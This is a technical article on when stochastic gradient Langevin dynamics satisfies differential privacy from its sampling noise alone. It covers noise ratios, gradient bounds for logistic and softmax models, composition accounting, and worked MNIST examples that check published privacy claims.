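# When Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Is Differentially Private Without Added Noise

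## Langevin sampling, differential privacy and sensitivity

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is an algorithm from Bayesian statistics. It takes small downhill steps on a loss, computes each step from a random batch of records, and adds Gaussian noise every time so that the parameters keep moving among all the values the data make plausible instead of settling on one best value. *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011) introduced it for datasets too large to read in full at every step. Differential privacy, which comes from computer science, is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person in the data, and analysts usually meet it by adding noise. *Privacy for Free* (Wang, Fienberg and Smola, 2015) connected the two by showing that the noise SGLD needs for sampling also gives differential privacy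 if the steps are small enough and no single record's gradient is too large.

### Sampling from a posterior

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior p(θ), a probability distribution over the parameters θ before any data come in, and a likelihood p(x | θ), the probability of a record x if the parameters are θ. After n records, the posterior is the updated distribution

p(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ p(θ) · p(x₁ | θ) · … · p(xₙ | θ).

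In simple cases the posterior has a formula. *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (2014) gives one for records that follow a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and known variance. With record variance 1, a standard normal prior and 100 records, the posterior for θ is normal with variance 1/101, which is a standard deviation of about 0.1.

Most models have no such formula, because ∝ omits a constant that can only be computed by integrating over all possible parameters. Analysts therefore draw samples from the posterior and average their predictions over the samples. Unlike a single best fit, this average reflects the uncertainty, and it also protects against overfitting. The obstacle in 2011 was computing time, since the usual sampling methods went through the whole dataset for every draw.

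SGLD needs neither the constant nor the whole dataset. Write ℓ(θ; x) = −log p(x | θ) for the loss on one record and r(θ) = −log p(θ) for the contribution of the prior. At step k the algorithm picks a random batch of b records and sets

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − (h/2) · [ ∇r(θₖ) + (n/b) · Σ ∇ℓ(θₖ; xᵢ) ] + √h · ξₖ,

where the sum runs over the batch and ξₖ is a fresh vector of independent standard normal numbers. The bracket estimates the gradient of the negative log-posterior. Its prior term involves no data. The factor n/b scales the batch up so that it stands in for all n records, and it matters a good deal for privacy: with 50,000 records and batches of 100, each record in the batch counts 500 times over. The step size h sets how far the parameters move, and the last term adds noise of variance h to every coordinate.

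Why h and not some other amount? Take a posterior for a single parameter that is normal with mean m and variance v, and use the full dataset, so that the added noise is the only randomness. The gradient at θ is then (θ − m)/v. Each step multiplies the distance from m by 1 − h/(2v) and adds noise, of variance c, say. Once the run has settled, its variance V stays the same from one step to the next, so V = (1 − h/(2v))² · V + c, which gives

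V = (c/h) · v / (1 − h/(4v)).

For small h the denominator is close to 1, so V matches the posterior variance v only if c = h. Doubling c would double the variance of the samples, and setting c = 0 would make the run converge to m. With c = h, the finite step still makes the variance slightly too large, by 2.6% at h = v/10, and the run diverges when h ≥ 4v.

Choosing the step size h involves a trade-off even without a privacy requirement. *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) compares four step sizes, with 10,000 steps at each, and h = 0.1 came closest to the target distribution. Larger steps spread the samples too widely, and small ones left part of the target unexplored.

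Batches also introduce randomness, because different batches give different gradients. Welling and Teh put the variance from this source at (h/2)² times the variance of the gradient estimate, which grows like n²/b, where h is the step size, n the number of records and b the batch size. This variance is proportional to h², while the variance of the added noise is proportional to h, so the added noise dominates when the steps are small enough. Their condition is that h·n²·λ/(4b) be far below 1, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance of the per-record gradients.

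Common practice is looser than Welling and Teh's condition. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) describes a step size proportional to 1/n as a common heuristic, which leaves the quantity in that condition of order n/b. *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Brosse, Moulines and Durmus, 2018) shows that, for large n, SGLD with this step size settles on a distribution far from the posterior and behaves much like ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

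### A factor of two between papers

Papers scale the update differently. Heller and Fetaya (2021), in *Can Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Provide Differential Privacy for Deep Learning?*, multiply the gradient by h/2, as Welling and Teh do. Wang and colleagues (2015) multiply it by the full step size, η, and add noise of variance η. By the calculation above, their version settles at variance v/2, half the correct value. *Extended Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Large-Scale Bayesian Variable Selection* (2020) expresses this discrepancy conveniently with a temperature τ that multiplies the noise variance in the h/2 update. The 2015 update corresponds to τ = 1/2, and its samples cluster too tightly.

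Ge, Huang and Wu (2026), in *Statistical and Privacy Guarantees for Deep M-Regression via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, average the gradient over the batch instead of scaling it up to n records, and set the noise with an adjustable inverse temperature γ.

| Source | Step taken along | Noise variance | In the notation used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welling and Teh; Heller and Fetaya | h/2 × gradient scaled to n records | h | the same |
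| Wang and colleagues | η × gradient scaled to n records | η | h = 2η, but with half the noise variance |
| Ge and colleagues | η × average gradient of the batch | 2η/γ | h = 2η/n, if γ = n |

Copying a privacy condition on the step size from one convention to another makes it wrong by a constant factor. For the 2015 paper, this error can make a run look more private than it is.

### What differential privacy requires

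Call two datasets neighbouring if they have the same size and differ in exactly one record. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set E of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ.

Swapping one person's record for another's can thus raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) explains the guarantee as a bound on additional risk. The definition limits the difference that one person's record makes, but the output may still reveal a lot about people in general.

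Suppose an attacker knows every record in a dataset except one and wants to tell from the output whether that record is Alice's or a particular alternative. Dong, Roth and Su build their theory on this test in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019). If the attacker accepts a false-alarm rate of α, the chance of a correct detection is at most e^ε · α + δ. With ε = 1, a negligible δ and a false-alarm rate of 5%, that chance is less than 14%.

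Differential privacy must hold for every pair of neighboring datasets, so protecting typical records is not enough. If one admissible record, however odd, would clearly change the distribution of the output, the guarantee fails for everyone.

Some papers instead compare datasets that differ by adding or removing one person. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this *unbounded differential privacy* in its glossary, and calls the replacement version *bounded differential privacy*. The choice affects the sensitivity of a sum. If each record's contribution has size at most G, adding or removing a record changes the sum by at most G, but replacing one can change it by 2G because one contribution is removed and another is added.

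### Sensitivity and the Gaussian mechanism

The sensitivity of a computed quantity is the most it can change when one record is replaced. For a vector, the size of the change is the Euclidean length of the difference. The Gaussian mechanism computes the quantity exactly, then adds normal noise with standard deviation proportional to the sensitivity.

Suppose a clinic wants to publish the average age of 1,000 patients, all aged 0 to 100. Replacing one patient changes the average by at most 100/1,000 = 0.1 years, so the sensitivity is 0.1. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the textbook formula for Gaussian noise gives a standard deviation of sensitivity × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, or about 0.97 years. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, proved that this formula adds more noise than necessary and that its scaling fails for large ε (the textbook theorem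 covers only ε below 1). Their exact condition reduces the standard deviation in this example to about 0.70 years.

The sensitivity is finite only because the clinic limits ages to 100 years. Without that limit, one record could move the average arbitrarily far, and no finite amount of noise would be enough for differential privacy.

In both formulas the sensitivity and the noise enter only through their ratio. Dong and colleagues turn that ratio into a privacy measure. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy, or μ-GDP, if telling neighbouring datasets apart from its output is at least as hard as telling a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 from one with mean μ and variance 1, on the strength of a single draw. The Gaussian mechanism satisfies this with μ equal to sensitivity divided by noise standard deviation. Noise of 0.1 years on the clinic's average would give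 μ = 1. The conversion to the older definition is exact: μ-GDP holds if and only if (ε, δ)-differential privacy holds for every ε ≥ 0 with

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The table applies the formula to four values of μ. Its second column gives the level to which an attacker can push the rates of false alarms and of misses at the same time, where blind guessing would give 50%.

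| μ | Both error rates | ε at δ = 0.00001 | Verdict of Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 2.0 | reasonably private |
| 1 | 31% | 4.4 | borderline |
| 3 | 7% | 16.7 | basically not private |
| 6 | 0.1% | 43 | almost no promise |

Although the verdicts are rules of thumb, the error rates behind them are not, and these rates are easier to interpret than an ε of 4.4. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) argue for μ as the main figure to report in machine learning, partly because the usual single pair (ε, δ) gives only one point on a curve of guarantees. For a mechanism with Gaussian noise, μ determines the entire curve.

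Three more facts extend these definitions from one published number to a long training run. The first is post-processing, which means that anything computed from a private output, without going back to the data, is at least as private as that output. The second is that privacy loss adds up over steps. The simplest accounting sums the ε's and the δ's, while under μ-GDP the squares of the μ's are summed. The third is that random minibatches reduce the loss, provided that nobody learns which records were in the batch. A step that is (ε, δ)-private for its batch of b records is (ln(1 + (b/n)(e^ε − 1)), (b/n)·δ)-private for the whole dataset of n records. For example, if ε = 1 and the batch holds 1% of the records, the step's ε for the whole dataset is about 0.017.

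Like the clinic's release, an SGLD update is a quantity computed from the data plus Gaussian noise. The clinic decided how much privacy it wanted and calculated the noise from that. Engineers who train neural networks privately usually do the same with DP-SGD, a form of stochastic gradient descent in which they cap each record's gradient (clipping) and then choose the noise. In SGLD, however, the noise must have standard deviation √h for the samples to have the right spread, and anyone who raises it for more privacy is sampling from a different distribution.

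Smaller steps help privacy in SGLD because one record's effect on an update shrinks in proportion to the step size h, while the noise shrinks only in proportion to √h. In DP-SGD, as Ge and colleagues point out, the noise shrinks as fast as the step. But smaller steps also mean more steps, the factor n/b magnifies the effect of every record in the batch, and nothing in the sampling theory caps the gradient of an unusual record. SGLD adds noise for sampling rather than privacy, which leaves open when that noise is enough for differential privacy.

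## Checking a single update: when the sampling noise hides one record

Whether the sampling noise hides one record in a single update depends on how far that record can move the parameters and how widely the noise scatters them. Both can be derived from the update rule in a few lines.

### The noise ratio

Give the attacker every advantage. The attacker knows the current parameters θₖ, knows which records are in the batch and what all but one of them contain, and then sees θₖ₊₁. The remaining record is either x or x′. In both cases the update starts from the same θₖ, and the prior and the other b − 1 records push it by the same amount. Before the noise comes in, the two possible results therefore differ only by

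(h/2) · (n/b) · [ ∇ℓ(θₖ; x) − ∇ℓ(θₖ; x′) ].

Now suppose that no record's gradient is longer than G, for any record the dataset may contain and any parameters the run can reach. Two such gradients are furthest apart when they point in opposite directions, so the bracket has length at most 2G. The sensitivity of the update is then at most

(h/2) · (n/b) · 2G = hnG/b.

The noise has standard deviation √h in every coordinate. The attacker thus has to tell apart two normal distributions that have the same spread and whose centres lie at most hnG/b from each other. Only the position along the line through the two centres helps with that, because the noise is equally strong in all directions. The number of parameters drops out, except in so far as it affects G. Dividing the sensitivity by the standard deviation gives the noise ratio

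s = (hnG/b) / √h = √h · nG/b.

By the definition of Gaussian differential privacy, an update with a known batch satisfies μ-GDP with μ = s.

The gradient of the prior does not appear in s because it depends only on θₖ, so it shifts both distributions by the same amount and leaves the distance between them unchanged. A normal prior therefore does not harm privacy, even though its gradient grows without limit as the parameters move away from zero. Wang and colleagues use the same fact in their proof, where they note that the update depends on the data only through the sum of the record gradients. However, the analyst must choose the prior without looking at the data, or it would carry information about the records too.

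The derivation also assumes that a batch contains each record at most once. Heller and Fetaya write the update with independent draws from the dataset, which can pick the same record twice and double its effect. With 60,000 records and batches of 256, this happens to a given record in about one update in 100,000, which is not negligible next to a δ of 0.00001.

### Two worked cases

Li, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *On Connecting Stochastic Gradient MCMC and Differential Privacy*, give 0.1 as the default step size for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Their step size multiplies the average gradient of the batch, so in the notation used here it corresponds to h = 2 × 0.1/60,000, or about 3.33 × 10⁻⁶. With batches of 256 and a gradient bound of G = 1, one record can move the parameters by at most 0.00078, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0018, and s is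 about 0.43.

An attacker who knows the batch can reduce the rates of false alarms and misses to 42% each at best, close to the 50% of blind guessing. At δ = 0.00001, the exact conversion gives ε ≈ 1.7. Wang and colleagues use the textbook formula for Gaussian noise, which requires ε below 1. At this δ, the formula covers only updates with s below about 0.21, so it can't be used to certify this one.

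If the batch stays secret, the protection is much stronger. Each record has only a 0.43% chance of being in the batch, so the subsampling rule lowers ε from 1.7 to about 0.018 for the dataset as a whole and reduces δ in proportion to that chance.

With G = 10 and everything else unchanged, s is about 4.3. The attacker can now bring both error rates down to 1.6%, and ε is about 27. Keeping the batch secret hardly helps, because for large ε the subsampling rule only subtracts about ln(n/b), which is 5.5 here, so ε is still about 21. A tenfold error in the gradient bound can turn a private update into one that offers almost no protection, and the error may not show up in the sampler's output.

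Here too, s depends on each paper's conventions. Li and colleagues add only half the noise variance that the h/2 update requires, which raises s in the first case from 0.43 to 0.61. In Wang and colleagues' update, with step size η, the ratio is 2√η · nG/b, so substituting η for h in the formula for s gives half the true value.

We can apply the same check to the MNIST experiment that Li and colleagues published. They cap each record's gradient at 4, use batches of about 245 images and let the step size fall as 0.1 · k^(−1/3), where k counts the updates. With their noise, the ratio is about 2.5 at the first update and stays above 1 for the first 262 updates. An attacker who knew the first batch could therefore bring both error rates down to about 10%. Since the sampling noise alone does not hide a record in the early batches, the ε of 0.10 that they report must come from the secrecy of the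 batches and from the way they add up the privacy loss over many steps.

### What the step size, the batch and the dataset do to the ratio

Since s is proportional to √h, making the step 100 times smaller makes s 10 times smaller. The table continues the example with 60,000 records and batches of 256.

| Step size h | Largest push by one record, G = 1 | Noise standard deviation | s for G = 1 | s for G = 10 |
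|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.33 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.078 | 0.018 | 4.3 | 43 |
| 3.33 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00078 | 0.0018 | 0.43 | 4.3 |
| 3.33 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0000078 | 0.00018 | 0.043 | 0.43 |

A tenfold larger gradient bound therefore requires a hundredfold smaller step. To keep s at or below a target s*, the analyst needs

h ≤ (s* · b/(nG))².

For s* = 0.5 and G = 1 the limit is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, so the default step from MNIST just passes.

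Above the limit, privacy requires more noise than sampling does. Sampling requires a variance of h, while privacy requires (hnG/b)²/s*², which grows with the square of h. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues uses the larger of two such variances. Early in a run, when the steps are large, it adds the privacy noise and does not yet sample from the posterior. Once the step size has fallen far enough, the sampling noise is larger and the algorithm is ordinary SGLD. In the top row of the table, a target of 0.5 would require 73 times the sampling variance even with G = 1.

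Small steps make successive samples more alike, which Wang and colleagues note as a drawback. A low s for one update does not indicate how many updates the analyst will need.

Larger batches reduce s because each record in them represents fewer others. Doubling b halves s, but it also doubles the computation per update and the chance that a given record takes part. If the batch is the whole dataset, s is √h · G, or 0.0018 in the first worked case, but privacy can no longer rely on hiding which records are in the batch.

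For a fixed batch size, s grows in proportion to n if h is fixed, and it still grows as √n under the common heuristic that h falls as 1/n. Under that heuristic, having ten times as many records makes a record in the batch about three times as visible, but each record is only a tenth as likely to be in the batch.

### Which models have a gradient bound

The analysis so far assumes that G is known. The model and the permitted records determine G, and in some models it is easy to find.

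Logistic regression predicts a label y, which is 0 or 1, from a vector of features z. The predicted probability of a 1 is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ·z)), and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label. Its gradient is

∇ℓ = (p − y) · z.

Since p − y lies between −1 and 1, the gradient is never longer than z. If every feature vector has norm at most R, then G = R for any parameters. The gradient is longest for records the model gets confidently wrong and close to zero for records it predicts well. An intercept adds a feature with constant value 1, which raises the bound to √(R² + 1).

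The factor of 2 in 2G is sometimes larger than necessary for this model. At θ = 0 every prediction is one half, so every gradient has norm at most R/2, and any two differ by at most R. But with two or more features and large parameters, the model can confidently misclassify two nearly opposite records, whose gradients then differ by almost 2R. A guarantee that must hold for every parameter value the run might reach therefore needs the full factor.

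A linear softmax model extends this to several classes. It has one weight vector per class and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The gradient for class c is the feature vector times a multiplier, which is the probability of c, or that probability minus 1 if c is the correct class. The vector of these multipliers has length at most √2, because in the worst case the model gives probability 1 to a single wrong class. The bound is therefore G = √2 · R.

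An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, so with pixel values between 0 and 1 its norm can reach 28. That gives G ≈ 40 and raises s in the first worked case from 0.43 to about 17. The guarantee covers every record that the rules allow, including an entirely white image, even though no real digit looks like that. Wang and colleagues suggest scaling all records down, or removing those with norms above a threshold set in advance.

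Scaling the pixels does lower s, but a smaller step size would lower it just as much. If the analyst divides every pixel by 28, the weights must be 28 times larger to make the same predictions, so the prior and the posterior must both be 28 times wider. A step of size h in the new units is then exactly a step of size h/784 in the old ones, so dividing h by 784 without scaling the pixels would give the same s.

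Linear regression with squared loss has no such bound. With a single feature z, an outcome y and normal noise with variance 1/β, the loss is β(y − θz)²/2, up to a constant. Its gradient is βz(θz − y), which grows without limit as θ moves away from y/z. Limiting the size of the records does not help, because the growth comes from θ.

A pair of datasets that Heller and Fetaya use makes this concrete. In one, every record is (z, cz) for a fixed z and a fixed slope c. In the other, a single record is (z/2, cz/2) instead. Both records lie on the same line, yet their gradients differ by

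(3/4) · βz² · |θ − c|.

With β = 1 and z = 1.8, as in their numerical example, and n, b and h from the first worked case, the two possible results are 0.52 · |θ − c| noise standard deviations apart. When θ is 1 away from the true slope c, the noise hides the difference reasonably well. If a run starts at θ = 0 and c = 100, the results of the first update are 52 standard deviations apart. The parameter comes within 1 of the slope in about a dozen updates, but an attacker who sees the early updates can already tell the two possible results apart.

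The analyst could exclude regions with huge gradients by proving that a run enters them only with a tiny probability. That probability could go into δ, and the largest gradient elsewhere could serve as G. But the proof would have to hold for every permitted dataset, including those that pull the parameters far from the starting point. SGLD by itself does not rule out any parameter values, because its normal noise has no maximum size. Logistic and softmax regression need no such proof, because their gradient bound holds everywhere. That bound depends on scores that are linear in the parameters, which networks with several layers do not have.

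### A bounded gradient is not a smooth loss

The gradient bound is easy to confuse with smoothness, another standard assumption. In the April version of the 2015 paper, the theorem that minibatch SGLD is differentially private assumes that the loss is "L-smooth", but the proof uses "the L-Lipschitz condition" to limit the sensitivity of the summed gradients to 2L. Of the two, only the Lipschitz condition supports the result.

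A loss is L-Lipschitz in θ if it changes by at most L for each unit that θ moves. For a differentiable loss this is the same as a gradient of length at most L, so L is the G of the derivation above. A loss is L-smooth if its *gradient* changes by at most L for each unit that θ moves:

‖∇ℓ(θ; x) − ∇ℓ(θ′; x)‖ ≤ L · ‖θ − θ′‖.

Privacy depends on how much the gradients of two records differ at the same parameter value. Smoothness does not bound this difference, because it only limits how much a single record's gradient changes between parameter values.

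Squared loss is the counterexample. Its second derivative is βz², so it is smooth with L = βz², which is 3.24 with the numbers above. Applying the theorem literally, with 3.24 as the gradient bound, gives s = 1.4. The actual ratio for the pair of datasets exceeds 1.4 when θ is more than 2.7 away from c, and it is 5.2 at a distance of 10.

"Smooth" is probably a slip for "Lipschitz", since the algorithm that the theorem refers to lists L as the Lipschitz constant. Heller and Fetaya also describe the paper as assuming a Lipschitz log-likelihood, and Li and colleagues cite it among works that make this common assumption. With this correction, the theorem no longer applies to squared loss with unbounded parameters, but it still applies to logistic and softmax regression.

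Neither property implies the other, as the table shows for linear models with feature vectors of norm at most R. Absolute loss, |y − θ·z|, has a bounded gradient that jumps where the prediction is exactly right. The jump does not matter for one update, because s is derived without comparing two parameter values.

| Loss | Gradient bound G | Smoothness constant |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | R | R²/4 |
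| Softmax | √2 · R | R²/2 |
| Squared | none | βR² |
| Absolute | R | none |

A loss can be Lipschitz in the parameters or in the data. Wang and colleagues' separate result on releasing one exact posterior sample requires a limit on how fast the log-likelihood changes as the record changes. Logistic loss has no such limit when the parameters are unbounded, since its slope in the record z can approach the norm of θ. *Differential privacy without sensitivity* (2016) gives an example with two records of opposite label, where the difference between their losses grows in proportion to the size of the parameter space, but the difference between their gradients never exceeds twice the Lipschitz constant in θ. A logistic model can therefore pass the check for an SGLD update and still fail the condition for an exact posterior sample.

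## Adding up the privacy loss over a whole run

Even if each update is very private, the whole run may not be. In the worked case with 60,000 records, batches of 256, G = 1 and h = 3.33 × 10⁻⁶, one update with a secret batch has an ε of about 0.018. Adding up the ε's of 10,000 such updates gives 180, which is too large to be a meaningful guarantee. Composition rules, which bound the total privacy loss over many steps, can give a far smaller total, and they have improved a lot since 2015.

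### The condition from 2015

Wang and colleagues have the analyst fix ε, δ and the number of updates K before the run. Of the two noise variances from which their algorithm takes the larger, one is the sampling variance h. The other comes from their privacy proof, and in the notation used here it is

32 · K · G² · h² · ln(2.5K/δ) · ln(2/δ) / ε².

Privacy therefore needs no extra noise once

h ≤ ε² / (32 · K · G² · ln(2.5K/δ) · ln(2/δ)).

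Both formulas contain 128 instead of 32 in the paper's notation, because its η equals h/2 and its sampling noise has variance η.

The theorem covers every parameter vector in the run, provided the starting point does not depend on the data. The analyst can therefore publish the whole chain, and the guarantee holds even if an intruder reads the algorithm's internal state.

Numbers make the proof easier to follow. Take K = 10,000, δ = 0.00001 and a target of ε = 0.66, with the records and batches from above. For one update with a known batch, the proof allows an ε of 0.078 and a δ of δ/(2K), and the textbook formula for Gaussian noise turns these into a variance. The batch is random and secret, so the subsampling rule multiplies the 0.078 by 2b/n, which leaves 0.00067. (The factor of 2 belongs to a simplified form of the rule that holds for ε below 1.) What remains is to combine the 10,000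 updates. By the advanced composition theorem, K updates with a loss of ε₁ each have a total loss of at most

√(2K · ln(1/δ′)) · ε₁ + K · ε₁ · (e^ε₁ − 1),

at the price of an additional δ′. With δ′ = δ/2 this comes to 0.33, and the paper rounds it up to twice the first term, or 0.66. Plain addition would have given 6.7. The total grows roughly with √K because the evidence from one update sometimes favours the true dataset and sometimes its neighbour, so that much of it cancels.

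The published constant contains a mistake, but the rounding makes up for it. The algorithm adds half the variance that the textbook formula requires for a sensitivity of 2G. With this smaller variance, the same proof gives 0.48 instead of 0.33, which is still below the target of 0.66. At δ = 0.00001, this margin is enough for the theorem to hold for ε up to about 7.

Plain SGLD need not wait for the end of the run. Wang and colleagues propose a step size that falls as 1/k and reaches the limit after a chosen fraction α of the updates:

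hₖ = α · ε² / (32 · G² · ln(2.5K/δ) · ln(2/δ) · k).

During the first αK updates the algorithm adds extra noise, and the analyst collects samples from the remaining (1 − α)K.

### What its authors warned about

Wang and colleagues say their result may be "too good to be true" and list several caveats. The most serious is that the constant and the logarithms can multiply to a few thousand for datasets of moderate size. In the example above, 128 times the two logarithms is about 34,000. Such factors determine the amount of noise here, although they rarely matter in the analysis of algorithms.

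The proof also needs a minimum number of updates, because the simplified subsampling rule fails for large ε. In the notation used here the requirement is

K ≥ ε² · n² / (32 · b² · ln(2/δ)).

According to the paper, a single pass through the data is covered only if the batch is about as large as the dataset, but this is too pessimistic for small ε. In the example, 61 updates are enough, about a quarter of a pass. At ε = 10, the minimum rises to 60 passes. Stopping early does not help, because the algorithm has already set its noise for the planned K.

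They recommend 2n passes over the data, arguing that private gradient descent needs at least n to get near the minimum. With 60,000 records and batches of 256, that means 28 million updates, and the largest step size that gives privacy without added noise falls to about 1.3 × 10⁻¹².

Their experiments support the warning. They trained logistic regressions on two standard classification datasets, Abalone and Adult, using several private methods. Private SGLD alone often did no better than output perturbation, and sometimes did slightly worse. Output perturbation fits the model once and adds noise to the result. A hybrid that starts from one private posterior sample worked reasonably well, but a different guarantee covers the hard part of its run.

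Multiplying the 2015 condition by K makes its content clearer. For constant steps, Kh is the Langevin time, the sum of the step sizes over the run, and the condition says

Langevin time ≤ ε² / (32 · G² · ln(2.5K/δ) · ln(2/δ)).

K now appears on the right-hand side only inside one logarithm. The theorem limits how far the chain may run in total, whether in a few large steps or many small ones. In the example, the limit is 0.000052.

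### A larger limit from the moments accountant

Li and colleagues attacked the constants. The 2015 proof divides δ among K updates, which is where ln(2.5K/δ) comes from. They use the moments accountant instead, a method from research on DP-SGD. For many values of λ, it bounds the average of e^(λ · loss), where the loss is the logarithm of the ratio between the output's probabilities under the two datasets. The logarithms of these bounds add up over the updates, and the analyst converts the total to ε and δ once, at the end. For a constant step size the resulting limit is

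h < 2ε² / (c² · K · G² · ln(1/δ)),

with the half-sized noise of their update. For steps that fall as k^(−1/3), which they prefer for accuracy, K^(2/3) · k^(1/3) replaces K and the constant changes. Neither constant has a formula. Li and colleagues find them with software, and the values depend on the other settings.

The theorem for decreasing step sizes also puts a lower limit on the step size, even though a smaller step at the same K can only help privacy. This limit comes from a lemma that covers only a limited range of noise levels.

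For an MNIST-sized problem with n = 50,000, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001, K = 10,000 and G = 1, the newer step-size limit is 0.103, while the 2015 limit is 1.54 × 10⁻⁶. Both limits apply to a step along the average gradient, for which the usual MNIST step size is 0.1. If the calculation is right, an ordinary run meets the privacy guarantee with ε = 0.1, while the older theorem requires steps too small to be useful.

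The ratio of 67,000 overstates the gain, however, because their limit falls as k^(−1/3). The limit of 0.103 can apply only to the first update, and it falls to 0.0048 by the last. Over the whole run, their schedule allows about 4,600 times as much Langevin time as the 2015 condition.

Li and colleagues described the sampler as standard "without any modification" in their 2017 preprint, although their algorithm clips the gradients. In the version they published in 2019, they changed the phrase to "with minor modification".

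### Exact accounting and the Langevin-time formula

Ge and colleagues work with the attacker's trade-off curve instead of converting to ε and δ along the way. The curve gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false-alarm rate. For one SGLD update with a known batch, it is the μ-GDP curve with μ equal to the noise ratio s.

Keeping the batch secret improves the curve. Dong and colleagues' rule for computing the improved curve averages the original with that of blind guessing, with weights b/n and 1 − b/n, and then makes the result symmetric and convex. This keeps information that the older subsampling rule loses, because a single pair of ε and δ cannot describe the improved curve. The theorem combines K updates by treating them as K independent observations in one test. The calculation uses clipping only to obtain the gradient bound G, so it also applies to a model whose gradients are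 bounded without clipping.

Computing the combined curve takes numerical work, but for long runs a central limit theorem gives a shortcut. If b/n is small and the individual noise ratios stay bounded, the run is approximately μ-GDP with

μ² ≈ 2 · (b/n)² · Σ χ(sₖ), where χ(u) = e^(u²) · Φ(3u/2) + 3Φ(−u/2) − 2.

For small u, χ(u) is close to u²/2. Inserting sₖ = √hₖ · nG/b then gives

μ² ≈ (b/n)² · Σ hₖ · n²G²/b² = G² · Σ hₖ,

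or

**μ ≈ G · √(Langevin time).**

The number of records and the batch size both cancel out. Halving the batch size doubles a record's effect on each update that uses it, but also halves the chance that an update uses it.

The shortcut requires many updates, a small b/n and a small s. For the requirement on s, Ge and colleagues consider the whole run and, in the notation used here, require G² · Σ hₖsₖ to be close to zero. A few early updates with a larger s therefore do little harm if they make up little of the Langevin time. When every batch contains the whole dataset, no approximation is necessary, because the squares of the s values add up exactly to G² times the Langevin time.

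The noise must also have its full variance h. Halving the variance, as Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues do in their updates, multiplies μ by √2.

The central limit theorem formula is best for planning a run, but it is not enough for a formal certificate. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021) points out that the formula's μ values are approximations, not strict upper bounds, and says they are likely to be inaccurate when there are few updates. The paper's numerical method does give upper bounds, so a numerical accountant is best for certifying a run.

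In *Differential privacy guarantees of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms*, Bertazzi, Johnston and colleagues (2025) bound the privacy loss from publishing a whole trajectory. Their bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, as μ² does in the formula above when the step size is constant. They measure the loss with Rényi differential privacy, which bounds an average of the probability ratio raised to a power. They derive the bound differently, using a theorem about continuous random motion to compare the probabilities of entire paths under neighbouring datasets.

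### The worked example, and what happens at G = 10

With h = 3.33 × 10⁻⁶ and K = 10,000, the Langevin time is 0.033. For G = 1, the short formula gives μ ≈ 0.18, which corresponds to ε ≈ 0.66 at δ = 0.00001. However, the noise ratio of 0.43 is not quite small enough for the short formula, and the formula with χ gives μ ≈ 0.22 and ε ≈ 0.81. With either value of μ, an attacker who sees all 10,000 parameter vectors can reduce the rates of false alarms and misses only to about 46% each.

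For ε = 0.66, the 2015 condition would allow a step size of 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ in its own convention, which corresponds to h = 5.2 × 10⁻⁹. That is about 650 times smaller than the example's step. The algorithm and its noise are the same in both calculations, so nearly all of the difference comes from the accounting.

For a run that follows Li and colleagues' limit, starting at 0.103, the formula gives μ ≈ 0.076 if the noise ratios are small. At δ = 0.00001 this means ε ≈ 0.25, not their figure of 0.1. The main reason appears to be that they define neighbouring datasets by replacing a record but use a lemma whose sensitivity is only G, as if a record were added or removed. With that smaller sensitivity, ε would be about 0.12.

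A tighter method cannot explain the rest of the gap. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that the central limit approach gives a smaller ε than the moments accountant at the same δ. Under replacement, the first step would have to stay below about 0.019 for ε = 0.1. The step sizes over the run would still sum to more than 800 times what the 2015 condition allows, so most of the improvement remains.

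With G = 10 and nothing else changed, s is now 4.3, so the short formula no longer applies. It would give μ = 1.8, which is already a weak guarantee, but a simple attack shows that the true guarantee is much weaker. Suppose the gradients of all other records have length 10 and point in the same direction throughout the run, and the attacker wants to know whether the last record's gradient matches them or points in the opposite direction.

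That record enters about 43 of the 10,000 batches. If its gradient is opposite to the others', it shifts the update by 4.3 noise standard deviations each time. The attacker counts the updates that land more than 3.5 standard deviations out in that direction. The expected count is about 2 if the record matches the others and about 36 if it doesn't. A cut-off at 12 separates the two cases with error rates below 1 in 10,000.

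Batches ten times larger would bring s back to 0.43, but μ would still be about 2.2. To bring μ back to 0.22 with the original batches, the analyst must make the steps 100 times smaller and keep K at 10,000, so the chain covers only a hundredth of the Langevin time.

### Why smaller steps do not buy privacy

A smaller step always reduced the privacy loss in the check of a single update, but over a whole run it does so only if the analyst doesn't take more steps to compensate. Every row of the table has the same Langevin time, 0.033, with n = 60,000, b = 256 and G = 1, and the short formula gives μ = 0.18 in each.

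| Step size h | Updates K | s | μ from the formula with χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.33 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 1.35 | 0.42 |
| 3.33 × 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 3.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 100,000 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
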